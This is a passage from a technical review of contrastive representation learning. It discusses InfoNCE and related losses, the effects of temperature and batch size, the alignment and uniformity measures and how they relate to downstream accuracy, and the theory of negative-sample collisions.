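With one or two negatives, the pentagon has a slightly lower loss than the uniform distribution. In the limit, the order reverses.

The error is too small to matter in practice. Expanding the kernel in cosines shows that, with one negative at this temperature, no distribution on the circle has a loss more than 0.001 below that of the uniform distribution. By comparison, the loss for two opposite points is 0.116 above that of the uniform distribution. An encoder that is aligned and uniform is therefore nearly optimal with a single negative, and exactly optimal in the limit of infinitely many.

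In this example, the ideal embeddings are almost the same for one negative as for infinitely many, so adding negatives would change very little if training always found them. The benefit of more negatives has to come from something else, such as how strongly the loss penalises embeddings that fall short of the ideal, or how reliably gradient descent improves them.

### What is known between one negative and infinitely many

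For other values of M, Koromilas and colleagues list the minimiser of the expected loss as unknown. Part of the argument for the one-negative case still applies. For every draw, the loss is $\log(1+\sum_i e^{(s_i-s^+)/\tau})$, where $s^+$ is the similarity of the positive pair and $s_i$ is the similarity to the i-th negative, so raising $s^+$ lowers the loss. If an encoder can align its positive pairs without changing the overall distribution of its embeddings, doing so should lower the expected loss at every M.

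The spread is harder to analyse. With two or more negatives, the logarithm contains several similarities, so the loss is no longer a pairwise energy and the standard theorems for pairwise energies do not apply. This difficulty disappears in the limit of infinitely many negatives, where *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) gives a second proof that the uniform distribution is the only minimiser. For large M, Whiteley's bounds give a partial answer at τ = 0.5 but are too loose at τ = 0.07.

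### How the positive couples the two terms

As in the derivation of the limit, the expected loss splits into an alignment term and the average logarithm of the denominator. At finite M the denominator still includes the positive, so the positive's similarity s⁺ appears in both terms. The second term therefore depends on alignment as well as spread, and improving alignment raises it. This effect, which disappears in the limit, weakens the pull between positives but does not reverse it, because the loss as a whole still falls when s⁺ rises.

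Several losses reduce or remove this coupling. They differ in what the anchor $u_i$ is compared with in the denominator:

| Loss | Terms in the denominator | Second term depends on positive pairs? | Expectation depends on batch size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | The positive, and one view of each other image | Yes | Yes |
| SimCLR | The positive, and both views of each other image | Yes | Yes |
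| DCL | Both views of each other image | Yes | Yes |
| DHEL | One view of each other image | No | Yes |
| Kernel losses | No denominator | No | No |

DCL, the decoupled contrastive loss of Yeh and colleagues, drops the positive from the second term. In the batch form, that term still compares the anchor with both views of every other image. Those two views are a positive pair, so the term still depends on how positive pairs are distributed. Koromilas and colleagues argue that this makes alignment and uniformity compete, because the loss pushes all the views to spread over the sphere without accounting for the fact that they come in positive pairs.

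That argument has the direction wrong for the expected loss. Let X be the sum of exponentials over the first views of the other images and Y the sum over their second views. X and Y have the same distribution, and the logarithm is concave, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{X+Y}{2}\right]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log X\right]$$

with equality when X and Y are equal, as they are if the two views of each image coincide. For a given spread of embeddings, DCL's second term is thus lowest when positive pairs are perfectly aligned, so the remaining coupling rewards alignment.

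DHEL, the decoupled hyperspherical energy loss that Koromilas and colleagues introduced, removes this coupling too. It compares the anchor only with the first views of the other images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\frac{u_i^{\top}v_i}{\tau}+\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{u_i^{\top}u_j/\tau}\right]$$

The expectation of its second term depends only on the overall distribution of the embeddings. DHEL has the same simplex minimisers for small batches and the same limit as InfoNCE, but Koromilas and colleagues also list its minimiser at finite batch sizes as unknown.

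Dropping the positive from the logarithm is a disadvantage when there are very few negatives. In a batch of two pairs, the sum contains a single exponential, which the logarithm cancels. The expected second term is then the mean dot product divided by τ, and two opposite points minimise it just as well as the uniform distribution. The table of arrangements shows that InfoNCE with one negative takes different values for these two arrangements, which is possible only because the positive is still inside the logarithm.

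### Kernel losses and batch size

Kernel losses remove the logarithm as well. In the form that Koromilas and colleagues study, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_A(u_i,v_i)+\frac{\gamma}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}K_U(u_i,u_j)$$

where both kernels are decreasing functions of squared distance and the weight γ > 0 sets the balance between the two terms. Each term is a plain average. The expectation of an average does not depend on how many items go into it, so the expected loss is the same for a batch of 32 as for a batch of 8,192. If $K_U$ is the Gaussian kernel, the proof from the section on measuring uniformity applies directly, and the uniform distribution is the only minimiser of the second term at every batch size.

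Minimising this loss is close to training on Wang and Isola's measures of alignment and uniformity, but their uniformity loss takes a logarithm within each batch, which brings back some dependence on batch size.

Smaller batches give noisier gradients with both InfoNCE and a kernel loss. With InfoNCE, changing the batch size also changes the function being minimised, whereas the expected kernel loss stays the same.

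For a single batch, the kernel loss has the same simplex optimum as InfoNCE when N is at most m + 1, provided that $K_U$ is also convex. Koromilas and colleagues also solve one larger case, N = 2m. If the derivatives of $K_U$ alternate in sign, as the Gaussian kernel's do, placing the pairs at the 2m points where the coordinate axes meet the sphere minimises the loss. In 128 dimensions, this case corresponds to a batch of 256. The Wasserstein measure of Fang and colleagues incorrectly gives these same points a perfect uniformity score.

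### Results with batches of 32 to 256

Koromilas and colleagues compared SimCLR, DCL, DHEL and two kernel losses, one with a Gaussian kernel and one with a logarithmic kernel. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another ten-class image dataset) and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, all for 200 epochs with batch sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256. For the losses with a temperature, they tried 11 values from 0.07 to 1, and for the kernel losses they tried several weights γ. They compared the median and quartiles of linear-probe accuracy over all these settings.

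DHEL was more accurate than SimCLR on every dataset and at every batch size. Both kernel losses had higher medians than SimCLR and DCL, and in several cases they also beat DHEL. The advantage was largest for small batches. DHEL's median was also always above DCL's, but their upper quartiles were similar. Much of DHEL's gain over DCL therefore seems to come from tolerating a badly chosen temperature, so a user who tunes the temperature would notice less of a gain.

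DHEL and the kernel losses, which were more accurate, spread the embeddings more evenly than SimCLR and DCL but left positive pairs further apart. On CIFAR-100, DHEL's embeddings used more than twice as many dimensions as those of its competitors. The Gaussian kernel loss came second in accuracy on CIFAR-10 despite having the worst combined score for alignment and uniformity.

Koromilas and colleagues do not know why DHEL aligns its pairs less well. One possible reason is that SimCLR and DCL compare each anchor with both views of the other images, which gives aligned views a small extra reward because the logarithm is concave. DHEL uses only one view, so it does not give this reward. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that weaker alignment did not hurt accuracy because some tasks depend on features that augmentation changes, which may make perfect alignment undesirable.

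The experiments do not show whether the advantage holds at scale. Koromilas and colleagues did not test large datasets, large batches or a queue like MoCo's, and they name all three as necessary next steps.

### When the temperature can shrink to zero

All the results so far keep the temperature τ fixed, but many image–text models learn it by gradient descent. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) showed that learning τ completely changes the minimisers for a finite dataset.

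Suppose the dataset has N pairs and every anchor's negatives are the partners of all the other anchors. If each positive is nearer to its anchor than every negative is, all the exponents in the loss are negative. As τ shrinks, they go to minus infinity and the loss goes to zero, its lowest possible value. This holds even if the embeddings are not evenly spread and the positives do not coincide with their anchors.

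For example, suppose three images have embeddings at 0°, 1° and 2° on the circle, with each positive at the same point as its anchor. At τ = 0.5, the loss is almost log 3 = 1.10, the value for a collapsed encoder, and far above the 0.095 of the triangle. The nearest negatives have a similarity of 0.99985, compared with 1 for the positives. At τ = 0.00001, this difference brings the loss below 0.000001, even though the embeddings still cover only 2° of the circle.

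Bangachev and colleagues mainly study the sigmoid loss, which Google's SigLIP image–text models use. It treats every combination of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no question about whether they match:

$$\sum_{i}\log\left(1+e^{-(u_i^{\top}v_i-b)/\tau}\right)+\sum_{i\neq j}\log\left(1+e^{(u_i^{\top}v_j-b)/\tau}\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is the embedding of an image, $v_i$ is the embedding of its text, and b is a similarity threshold that is also adjusted during training. The loss can approach zero if all matching pairs have similarities above b and all mismatched pairs have similarities below it. Conversely, whenever the loss approaches zero, the embeddings approach an arrangement in which a single threshold separates the similarities of matching pairs from those of mismatched pairs, possibly with a margin of zero.

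InfoNCE requires less than the sigmoid loss, because its softmax compares each anchor only with that anchor's own candidates. Suppose one image has a similarity of 0.3 to its text and at most 0.2 to other texts, while another has 0.9 to its text and 0.8 to a wrong one. InfoNCE can reach zero loss because each image can have its own threshold, but the sigmoid loss cannot, because it uses a single threshold that would have to be both below 0.3 and above 0.8.

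If τ and b are fixed instead, the minimisers of the sigmoid loss are more constrained. For datasets that are small relative to the dimension, *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* reports that the loss has the same simplex optimum as InfoNCE when 1/τ, the factor multiplying the similarities, is large enough. For other settings, Bangachev and colleagues describe a degenerate optimum from earlier work, in which all the images collapse to one point and all the texts to the opposite point. Every image-text pair is then as dissimilar as possible, which lowers the loss on the many mismatched pairs but raises it on the few matching ones.

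### Why this does not contradict the limit

Theorem 1 fixes the temperature and lets the number of negatives grow, whereas the zero-loss result of Bangachev and colleagues fixes the dataset and lets the temperature fall. They proved that for a given threshold and margin, the number of pairs that fit on the sphere is at most exponential in the dimension. This leaves ample room for practical datasets. SigLIP 2, for instance, has about 10¹⁰ pairs in about 1,000 dimensions. But with infinitely many distinct embeddings in a fixed dimension, some negatives come arbitrarily close to the anchor, so no positive margin can hold for all of them.

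For a finite dataset, the sigmoid loss still puts some pressure on the embeddings to spread out. When the best threshold separates positive from negative pairs with margin δ, the loss at low temperature is roughly $e^{-\delta/\tau}$, so at a fixed low temperature a wider margin gives a much lower loss. If the positives coincide, the margin is widest when the closest two embeddings are as far apart as possible, which on the circle means equal spacing. Crowded embeddings can also approach zero loss, but only at a far lower temperature.

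Trained SigLIP models partly fit this description. Bangachev and colleagues measured eight of them on ImageNet's validation images. After they set aside the 5% of matching pairs with the lowest similarity and the 5% of mismatched pairs with the highest, one threshold separated the remaining matching pairs from the mismatched ones in every model, with margins between 0.010 and 0.014. But the matching pairs were far from aligned. Their mean similarity was between 0.095 and 0.138, which corresponds to an angle of more than 80°.

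In all eight models, a flat boundary also perfectly separated the image embeddings from the text embeddings, a pattern known as the modality gap. Bangachev and colleagues proved that if all matching pairs have positive similarity, all mismatched pairs have negative similarity, and there are at least m + 2 pairs, then a flat boundary exists with all the images on one side and all but at most m of the texts on the other. The trained models don't meet the second condition, because at least 5% of their mismatched pairs had positive similarity, so the theorem makes the observed gap plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

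The theory describes which embeddings have zero loss but does not guarantee that training finds them. In experiments on synthetic data, Bangachev and colleagues reached well-separated embeddings when they trained the temperature along with the embeddings. When they fixed the temperature at a very low value, the loss did not approach zero and the pairs did not separate, although arrangements with almost zero loss existed at that temperature. They attribute the failure to the absence of the gradual path that a falling temperature provides.

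## Whether the two measures track downstream accuracy

Wang and Isola tested the link between the two measures and accuracy on 523 encoders, which they trained in four settings:

| Data | Encoders | Positive pairs | Downstream task |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, images in ten classes | 306 | Two augmentations of an image | Classifying the image |
| NYU-Depth-V2, indoor photographs | 64 | Two augmentations of an image | Predicting depth |
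| ImageNet-100 | 45 | Two augmentations of an image | Classifying the image |
| BookCorpus, text from books | 108 | Neighbouring sentences | Judging whether film and product reviews are positive |

Each encoder minimised a weighted sum of InfoNCE, the alignment loss and the uniformity loss, and any of the three weights could be zero. Wang and Isola also varied the temperature, the powers α and t, the batch size, the embedding dimension, the learning rate and the length of training. They measured the alignment and uniformity losses on held-out data and plotted each encoder as a point, coloured by its downstream performance. In all four settings, encoders with low values of both losses performed well.

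The agreement between the two measures and downstream accuracy is less impressive because the encoders vary so widely. Some runs weighted alignment so heavily that the encoder collapsed, and almost any measure of spread can tell a collapsed encoder from a working one. The plots are weaker evidence that the measures correctly rank working encoders, which are what an engineer usually has to choose among.

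### Training on the two measures alone

Wang and Isola also dropped InfoNCE and trained encoders on the alignment and uniformity losses alone. Except on full ImageNet, the table compares the best encoder of each kind, which they picked by cross-validation on the training set:

| Task | InfoNCE | Alignment and uniformity losses |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet-100 | 72.80% | 74.60% |
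| ImageNet | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Film reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Product reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

On image tasks, training on the two measures mostly gave results close to those from training on InfoNCE. On ImageNet, the InfoNCE figure is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the figure for the two measures comes from a single run. For depth prediction, training on the two measures gave a slightly lower error than InfoNCE from one layer of the network (0.7014 against 0.7024) and a slightly higher one from the layer before it (0.7592 against 0.7575).

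On the review tasks, training with the InfoNCE loss gave accuracy about three to four points higher than training on the two measures, so the measures were not a full substitute for it. The loss here differs from the one in the theorem because the text method, Quick-Thought Vectors, uses a different encoder for each sentence in a pair and normalises the embeddings only for evaluation.

On STL-10, accuracy stayed fairly high as long as neither the alignment loss nor the uniformity loss had more than about four times the other's weight. With far more weight on alignment, the encoder collapsed. A short calculation shows why there is a threshold. When all the embeddings are close together, the uniformity loss is approximately −tR, where R is the mean squared distance between random pairs. The alignment loss is A, the mean squared distance between positive pairs. With weight a on alignment and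 b on uniformity, the total loss is aA − btR. Shrinking all the distances brings this total closer to zero, which lowers it if it is positive, that is, if a/b is greater than tR/A. At t = 2, if R is twice A, the threshold is 4.

### The fine-tuning test

A correlation across encoders can't show that alignment and uniformity cause good accuracy, because a better learning rate, for example, might improve all three. Wang and Isola therefore took one STL-10 encoder, trained with InfoNCE at τ = 2.5, and continued training it on the alignment loss alone, the uniformity loss alone, or both. At each checkpoint, they trained a new linear classifier on the embeddings. Optimising either loss alone made the other worse and lowered accuracy, while optimising both raised accuracy steadily.

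The starting encoder had a lot of room to improve because it was trained at τ = 2.5. At that temperature, InfoNCE pushes the anchor away from a negative at the same point only 2.2 times as hard as from one at the opposite point, so training had put little pressure on close pairs to separate.

Wang and Isola concluded that the two properties "causally affect" performance, but they varied these properties only indirectly, by changing the training loss. Changing the loss changes the network's weights, which can also alter other features of the embeddings, such as the arrangement of classes. In their test, which used one architecture and one set of augmentations, training that improved both measures also improved accuracy, and sacrificing either one lowered accuracy. Two encoders with the same alignment and uniformity might still differ in accuracy.

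### How the temperature shares out the repulsion

The temperature offers a separate test of whether more uniform embeddings are better, because lowering it makes them more uniform. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, started from the gradient of InfoNCE for a single anchor. Let $s^+$ be the anchor's similarity to its partner and $s_i$ its similarity to negative i, and let p and $p_i$ be the probabilities that the softmax assigns to them. Then

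$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s^+}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}=\frac{p_i}{\tau}$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so the pushes away from the negatives add up to exactly the pull towards the positive. Each negative's share of the total push is

$$r_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Wang and Liu proved that these shares become more concentrated as τ falls, unless all the negatives are equally similar to the anchor. Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a dog, one negative shows another dog and has a similarity of 0.7, and the other 4,095 negatives are spread uniformly in 128 dimensions. At τ = 1, the second dog receives 0.05% of the push, about twice an equal share. At τ = 0.3 it receives 0.24%, and at τ = 0.07 it receives 71%.

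The two extremes of temperature give much simpler losses. As τ goes to zero in $\log(1+\sum_i e^{(s_i-s^+)/\tau})$, every term with $s_i$ below $s^+$ vanishes, and the largest of the remaining terms dominates the sum. The loss approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\max}-s^+,\,0)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity of the nearest negative. All the other negatives drop out. When Wang and Liu trained on this limit, the encoder learned nothing useful. Collapse is one danger here, since a collapsed encoder has $s_{\max}=s^+$ and therefore a loss of zero, the minimum.

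As τ goes to infinity, all the exponents become small, and a first-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}\approx\log(M+1)+\frac{M}{(M+1)\,\tau}\,\big(\bar s-s^+\big)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity of the negatives. Now every negative receives the same push, however close it is. In expectation, the spread term is just the mean dot product of random pairs, which misses balanced clusters.

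Wang and Liu trained on this second limit and measured a probe accuracy of 74.8% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on ImageNet-100, compared with 83.3% and 75.1% for InfoNCE at τ = 0.3. When they applied the same loss to only the 4,095 negatives nearest to each anchor, accuracy rose to 84.8% and 74.3%. The softmax therefore seems to help mostly by focusing the loss on close negatives.

### Accuracy peaks at a moderate temperature

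Between the extremes, Wang and Liu trained encoders at 12 temperatures on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 and a ResNet-18 on the others. The table shows linear-probe accuracy, in per cent, for eight of the temperatures:

| τ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76.10 | 49.80 | 88.96 | 63.91 |
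| 0.07 | 79.75 | 51.82 | 92.55 | 71.53 |
| 0.1 | 81.82 | 52.46 | 94.21 | 74.59 |
| 0.2 | 83.78 | 56.05 | 95.46 | 75.41 |
| 0.3 | 83.27 | 56.44 | 95.47 | 75.10 |
| 0.5 | 82.54 | 54.17 | 94.66 | 71.10 |
| 0.7 | 82.69 | 50.99 | 94.17 | 69.03 |
| 1 | 82.21 | 48.33 | 92.07 | 65.49 |

(For ImageNet-100 at τ = 1, Wang and Liu give 63.57% elsewhere in the same work.)

Accuracy peaks at τ = 0.2 or 0.3 on every dataset, but uniformity keeps improving as the temperature falls. On ImageNet-100, the uniformity loss was −3.08 at τ = 1, −3.69 at τ = 0.3 and −3.92 at τ = 0.07, close to the minimum of −3.94 for 128 dimensions at t = 2. Lowering τ from 0.3 to 0.07 made the embeddings more uniform but reduced accuracy by 3.6 points.

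Some of Wang and Isola's 1.8-point gain on ImageNet-100 may come from comparison with an InfoNCE encoder trained at a poor temperature. Their best InfoNCE encoder there used τ = 0.07, and in Wang and Liu's experiments, raising τ from 0.07 to 0.2 added 3.9 points. The two setups differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. On full ImageNet, where the InfoNCE encoder used τ = 0.2, Wang and Isola's gain was only 0.2 points.

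### The uniformity–tolerance dilemma

Wang and Liu explain the peak by what they call the uniformity–tolerance dilemma. Embeddings have to spread out for a classifier to separate them. But the negatives nearest to a photograph of a dog are likely to be other dogs, and at a low temperature the loss pushes mostly on these, which breaks up the class. They measured this with tolerance, the mean similarity of two images from the same class. On CIFAR-100, tolerance fell from 0.34 at τ = 1 to 0.10 at τ = 0.07. Computing tolerance requires labels, so it is useful for diagnosis but not for unsupervised training.

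*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) adopts this diagnosis and proposes a temperature that adapts during training. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) makes the related criticism that the two original measures compare individual samples and ignore classes. It proposes replacements that compare alignment within and between classes.

However, a second explanation fits the same peak. Wang and Liu found that positive pairs also move apart as the temperature falls, so low temperatures give good uniformity with poor alignment, and high temperatures give the reverse. If both properties matter, Wang and Isola's account also predicts a peak in between. Varying the temperature alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because tolerance and alignment change together.

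The experiments restricted to near negatives help to separate them. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 encoders:

| Training loss | Uniformity loss | Tolerance | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, τ = 0.07 | −3.86 | 0.04 | 79.75% |
| InfoNCE, τ = 0.3 | −3.60 | 0.18 | 83.27% |
| InfoNCE, τ = 1 | −2.96 | 0.37 | 82.21% |
| Simple loss, all negatives | −1.68 | 0.61 | 74.83% |
| Simple loss, 4,095 nearest negatives | −3.85 | 0.03 | 84.84% |

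On CIFAR-10, the first and last encoders have almost the same uniformity and tolerance, but the last is 5 points more accurate. Low tolerance therefore cannot explain the first encoder's lower accuracy. The difference must come from something that neither uniformity nor tolerance captures, possibly alignment. Low tolerance also cannot explain the result on SVHN, where the last loss gave lower tolerance than InfoNCE at τ = 0.07 but higher accuracy (94.99% against 92.55%). On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the more accurate encoder did have the higher tolerance, so the dilemma remains a possible explanation there.

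### Sentences, recommendations and sensors

Researchers soon applied the two measures to text as well as images. In *SimCSE* (2021), Gao, Yao and Chen trained sentence embeddings by passing each sentence through the language model BERT twice and treating the two resulting embeddings as a positive pair. The two differed because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Gao and colleagues used the two measures to explain the improvement over BERT's original embeddings: the originals were well aligned but crowded together, and contrastive training spread them out while keeping them aligned.

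DirectAU (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses the two measures as the training loss of a recommender system. A positive pair is a user and an item the user has chosen. The alignment loss brings their representations together, and separate uniformity losses spread out the users and the items. With a simple encoder that stores one vector for each user and item, DirectAU gave better recommendations than more elaborate systems on three public datasets.

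Other researchers use the measures mainly as a check on training. *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (2026) reports them for models that match sensor readings with text. A model trained only to write captions had poor alignment and crowded embeddings, which is consistent with collapse. This is the least demanding use because the measures only need to detect a gross failure.

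Predicting how well a model will do after further training is harder. *llm-jp-modernbert* (2025) tracked both measures while training a Japanese language model. After 100,000 steps, the measures mostly fluctuated, with one improving as the other got worse. The paper also notes that their values in a pretrained model do not correlate with their values after supervised fine-tuning, so a pretrained model with good scores may not become a good sentence encoder.

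### When the measures predict well

The strongest recent evidence for the measures comes from models that match images with text. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, combined five sizes of image encoder with six sizes of text encoder and trained all 30 pairs on about 12 million captioned images. They scored each model on 30 zero-shot tasks, without training it on them. For instance, the model classifies a photograph by picking the class whose text description has the embedding most similar to the photograph's.

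For most image encoders, the score rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. A larger text encoder improved uniformity by spreading the image embeddings more evenly, but it worsened alignment by moving images and their captions further apart. The score began to fall roughly where the loss of alignment outweighed the gain in uniformity.

Char and colleagues then used linear regression to predict each model's average score from its alignment and image uniformity, which they measured on 5,000 captioned photographs. When they predicted each model's score from the other 29 models, the regression explained 81% of the variance, or 88% with photographs from a different dataset. Leaving those two datasets out of the scores barely changed the result. In a stricter test, they held out all the models with a given image encoder. The predictions still followed the general trend,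 but they included a decline for the largest image encoder that did not occur.

Weight decay penalises large weights. Strengthening it on the text encoder raised the scores of four declining models by 1.7 to 2.7 points, improved their alignment and did not worsen their image uniformity. Char and colleagues call the measures correlates of the decline and do not claim that they cause it.

This result may not hold for other tasks or models. The alignment loss is close to the task itself here, because zero-shot classification compares images with text. A linear probe ignores the text encoder, and these models' probe accuracy never fell as the text encoder grew, even where alignment got worse. A formula that used only the sizes of the two encoders predicted the scores better than the geometry did, explaining 95% of the variance. All 30 models had the same training data and loss, so they differed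 in fewer ways than models from different laboratories do.

*What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a related measure, the overlap between the similarities of positive pairs and those of negative pairs. One training method reduced the overlap and another increased it, but both lowered the benchmark score, by 1.2 and 0.3 points respectively. Two methods with similar overlap differed by 5.1 points. The paper's explanation is that retrieval depends on how candidates rank for each query, which a distribution over all pairs does not record, so every search can succeed even if the two distributions overlap. Alignment and uniformity are also averages over all pairs, so they don't record the ranking for each query either.

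### Alignment depends on the definition of a positive pair

The alignment loss is an average over positive pairs, so it changes when the augmentations change, even if the encoder does not. Comparing the alignment losses of encoders trained with different augmentations can therefore be misleading.

Liu, Tang and Liu (2024), in *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning*, studied encoders for the nodes of a graph, such as products in a network of purchases. Their augmentations delete connections and node features at random. As the deletion rate rose, alignment got worse, but accuracy could improve until so much was missing that accuracy fell sharply. When accuracy improved, nodes were farther from the centres of other classes but no closer to the centre of their own.

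Liu and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the classification loss. It contains the terms −3δ² − 2δ, where δ² is the mean squared distance between a node and its augmented copy, so weaker alignment lowers the bound. As they acknowledge, a smaller lower bound allows a better classifier but does not guarantee one. Their experiments are more convincing than the bound. They show that when the augmentations differ, the encoder with the lowest alignment loss need not be the best. They do not show that worse alignment would help if the augmentations stayed the same.

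The scale of the embeddings causes a similar problem. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) applied the alignment loss to the internal features of image generators. The generated images improved during training, but the alignment loss rose, largely because the variance of the features grew. Distances on the unit sphere can't grow this way, so the alignment loss is easier to interpret there.

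### The loss acts on one layer and the probe reads another

The theorem describes the output of the projection head, but the linear probe usually uses an earlier layer, as in SimCLR. Suppose this earlier layer produces two blocks of numbers, a and b, and the head drops b and scales a to length 1. Alignment and uniformity then depend only on a. If two encoders have the same a, but b records the colours that augmentation changes in one and is noise in the other, they can have very different probe accuracies despite identical scores on both measures.

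Wang and Isola measured alignment and uniformity on the encoder's output, but did not always test downstream performance on that layer. They used the output for the review tasks, earlier layers for ImageNet, ImageNet-100 and depth prediction, and both for STL-10. On STL-10, for the encoder trained on the two measures alone, a linear classifier reached 81.15% on the output and 84.43% on the layer before it. A classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest neighbours did better on the output, at 78.89% against 76.78%. The encoder trained with InfoNCE showed the same pattern. One plausible reason is that nearest neighbours depend directly on the distances that the loss shapes, while a linear classifier can pick out useful directions and ignore the rest.

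This is a practical problem for anyone comparing published models, because developers usually discard the projection head after training. Researchers must then measure uniformity on a layer that the loss never directly spread out. In a standard ResNet, each coordinate of a feature vector at this layer is an average of non-negative numbers. No two vectors can therefore have a negative cosine similarity, so the features cannot be uniform on the sphere.

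Features with poor uniformity can still be excellent for classification. For instance, we can start with embeddings that are uniform in 128 dimensions and add the same vector of length 10 to each, at a right angle to all the original directions. After the embeddings are scaled back to length 1, almost every pair has a similarity of about 0.99, and the uniformity loss at t = 2 rises from −3.94 to about −0.04, nearly the value for collapse. A linear classifier that uses the features before scaling loses no accuracy, since it can give the added direction zero weight.

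### Comparisons of published models

Two studies from 2026 compared many published image models, and both measured spread on the layer before the head. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested 260 models on six main datasets. They used Self-Cluster instead of the Gaussian measure. Self-Cluster rescales the squared similarities of random pairs so that uniform embeddings score 0 and collapsed ones score 1. It depends only on second moments, so, like the Wasserstein measure, it can't distinguish points split evenly among the corners of a square from points spread uniformly around the circle.

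The rank correlation between Self-Cluster and linear accuracy depended on how the models had been trained. For the 32 models trained without labels, it was between −0.63 and −0.91 on five of the six datasets, so models with better-spread features were usually more accurate. On the sixth, a set of satellite images, it was −0.25 and not statistically significant. For the 209 models trained with labels, it was not significant on any dataset. The correlation also varied by architecture, and was significant on five datasets for ResNets but on none for vision transformers.

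The correlation also depended on the classifier. Over all 260 models, the correlation with linear accuracy was weak, no stronger than −0.30. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, it was between −0.36 and −0.60. As in Wang and Isola's experiments, spread seems to matter more for classifiers that rely on distances.

*IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) tested the Gaussian uniformity loss itself and the Wasserstein measure of Fang and colleagues on 33 models trained without class labels, including several trained on images with text. Neither measure correlated consistently with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, though both gave some information about it. The study did not test alignment, so it is evidence against choosing a model by uniformity alone, not against using alignment and uniformity together. Its result could differ from that of Arputharaj and colleagues because of the measure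 or the mix of models. With about 30 models in each group, a few unusual ones could also have a large effect.

In both studies, a better predictor of accuracy was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the set of embeddings. A helix, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it extends in three directions. Mordacq and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be higher when intrinsic dimension was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.74. Arputharaj and colleagues found correlations between −0.46 and −0.88 for models trained without labels, on the five datasets where Self-Cluster also worked.

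Embeddings that fill the whole sphere have the highest possible intrinsic dimension, but a curved, low-dimensional set can still extend in many directions. When Mordacq and colleagues tracked DINO during training, its intrinsic dimension fell while its effective rank and accuracy rose. Effective rank measures how evenly the features use the available directions. Good embeddings may therefore be widely spread without coming close to the uniform distribution that minimises the second term of the limiting loss.

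## Why more negatives help, and when they do not

The infinite-negatives limit seemed a good guide to practice partly because encoders tended to improve when researchers trained them with more negatives. A year before Wang and Isola's theorem, however, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, gave a reason to expect the opposite. Some of the negatives for a photograph of a dog are other dogs. If the data fall into C equally common classes, the chance that at least one of M negatives shares the anchor's class is

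$$q_M=1-\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)^M$$

With ten classes, this chance of a collision is 10% at M = 1, 65% at M = 10 and nearly 100% at M = 256. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, MoCo's queue of 65,536 negatives holds about 66 images of the anchor's class on average.

### The cost of a collision

Arora and colleagues assume that the data come from hidden classes. A positive pair is two independent draws from one class, and each negative comes from a class picked at random. The downstream task is to tell the classes apart with a mean classifier, which assigns each input to the class whose mean embedding has the largest dot product with the input's embedding. The best linear classifier has a loss at least as low, so an upper bound on the mean classifier's loss also holds for the best linear classifier. On two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, the mean classifier reached 92.0% accuracy on contrastive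 embeddings, close to the 93.2% of a trained linear classifier.

For one negative, the argument needs only Jensen's inequality. The loss is $\log_2(1+e^{-v})$, where v is the anchor's similarity to its partner minus its similarity to the negative. This function is convex, so replacing the partner and the negative with the means of their classes can only lower the average loss. After the replacement, v is exactly the margin by which the mean classifier prefers the right class to the wrong one. If the two classes are the same, which happens with probability $q_1$, the margin is 0 and the loss is 1. The contrastive loss is therefore at least $(1-q_1)\mathcal{L}_{\sup}+q_1$, which rearranges to

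$$\mathcal{L}_{\sup}\leq\frac{\mathcal{L}-q_1}{1-q_1}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\sup}$ is the loss of the mean classifier. For many negatives, Arora and colleagues separate out the draws with a collision and get a bound of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\sup}(\hat f)\leq\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\neq}(f)+\beta\,s(f)+\eta\,\mathrm{Gen}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained encoder, and f is any encoder the network could have learned. $\mathcal{L}_{\neq}$ is the contrastive loss without collisions, s measures how widely embeddings spread within a class, and Gen is the error from finite data. The coefficient β is about M/C when M is much smaller than C, so the bound gets worse as M grows. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) extends this framework, but its coefficient still grows with M.

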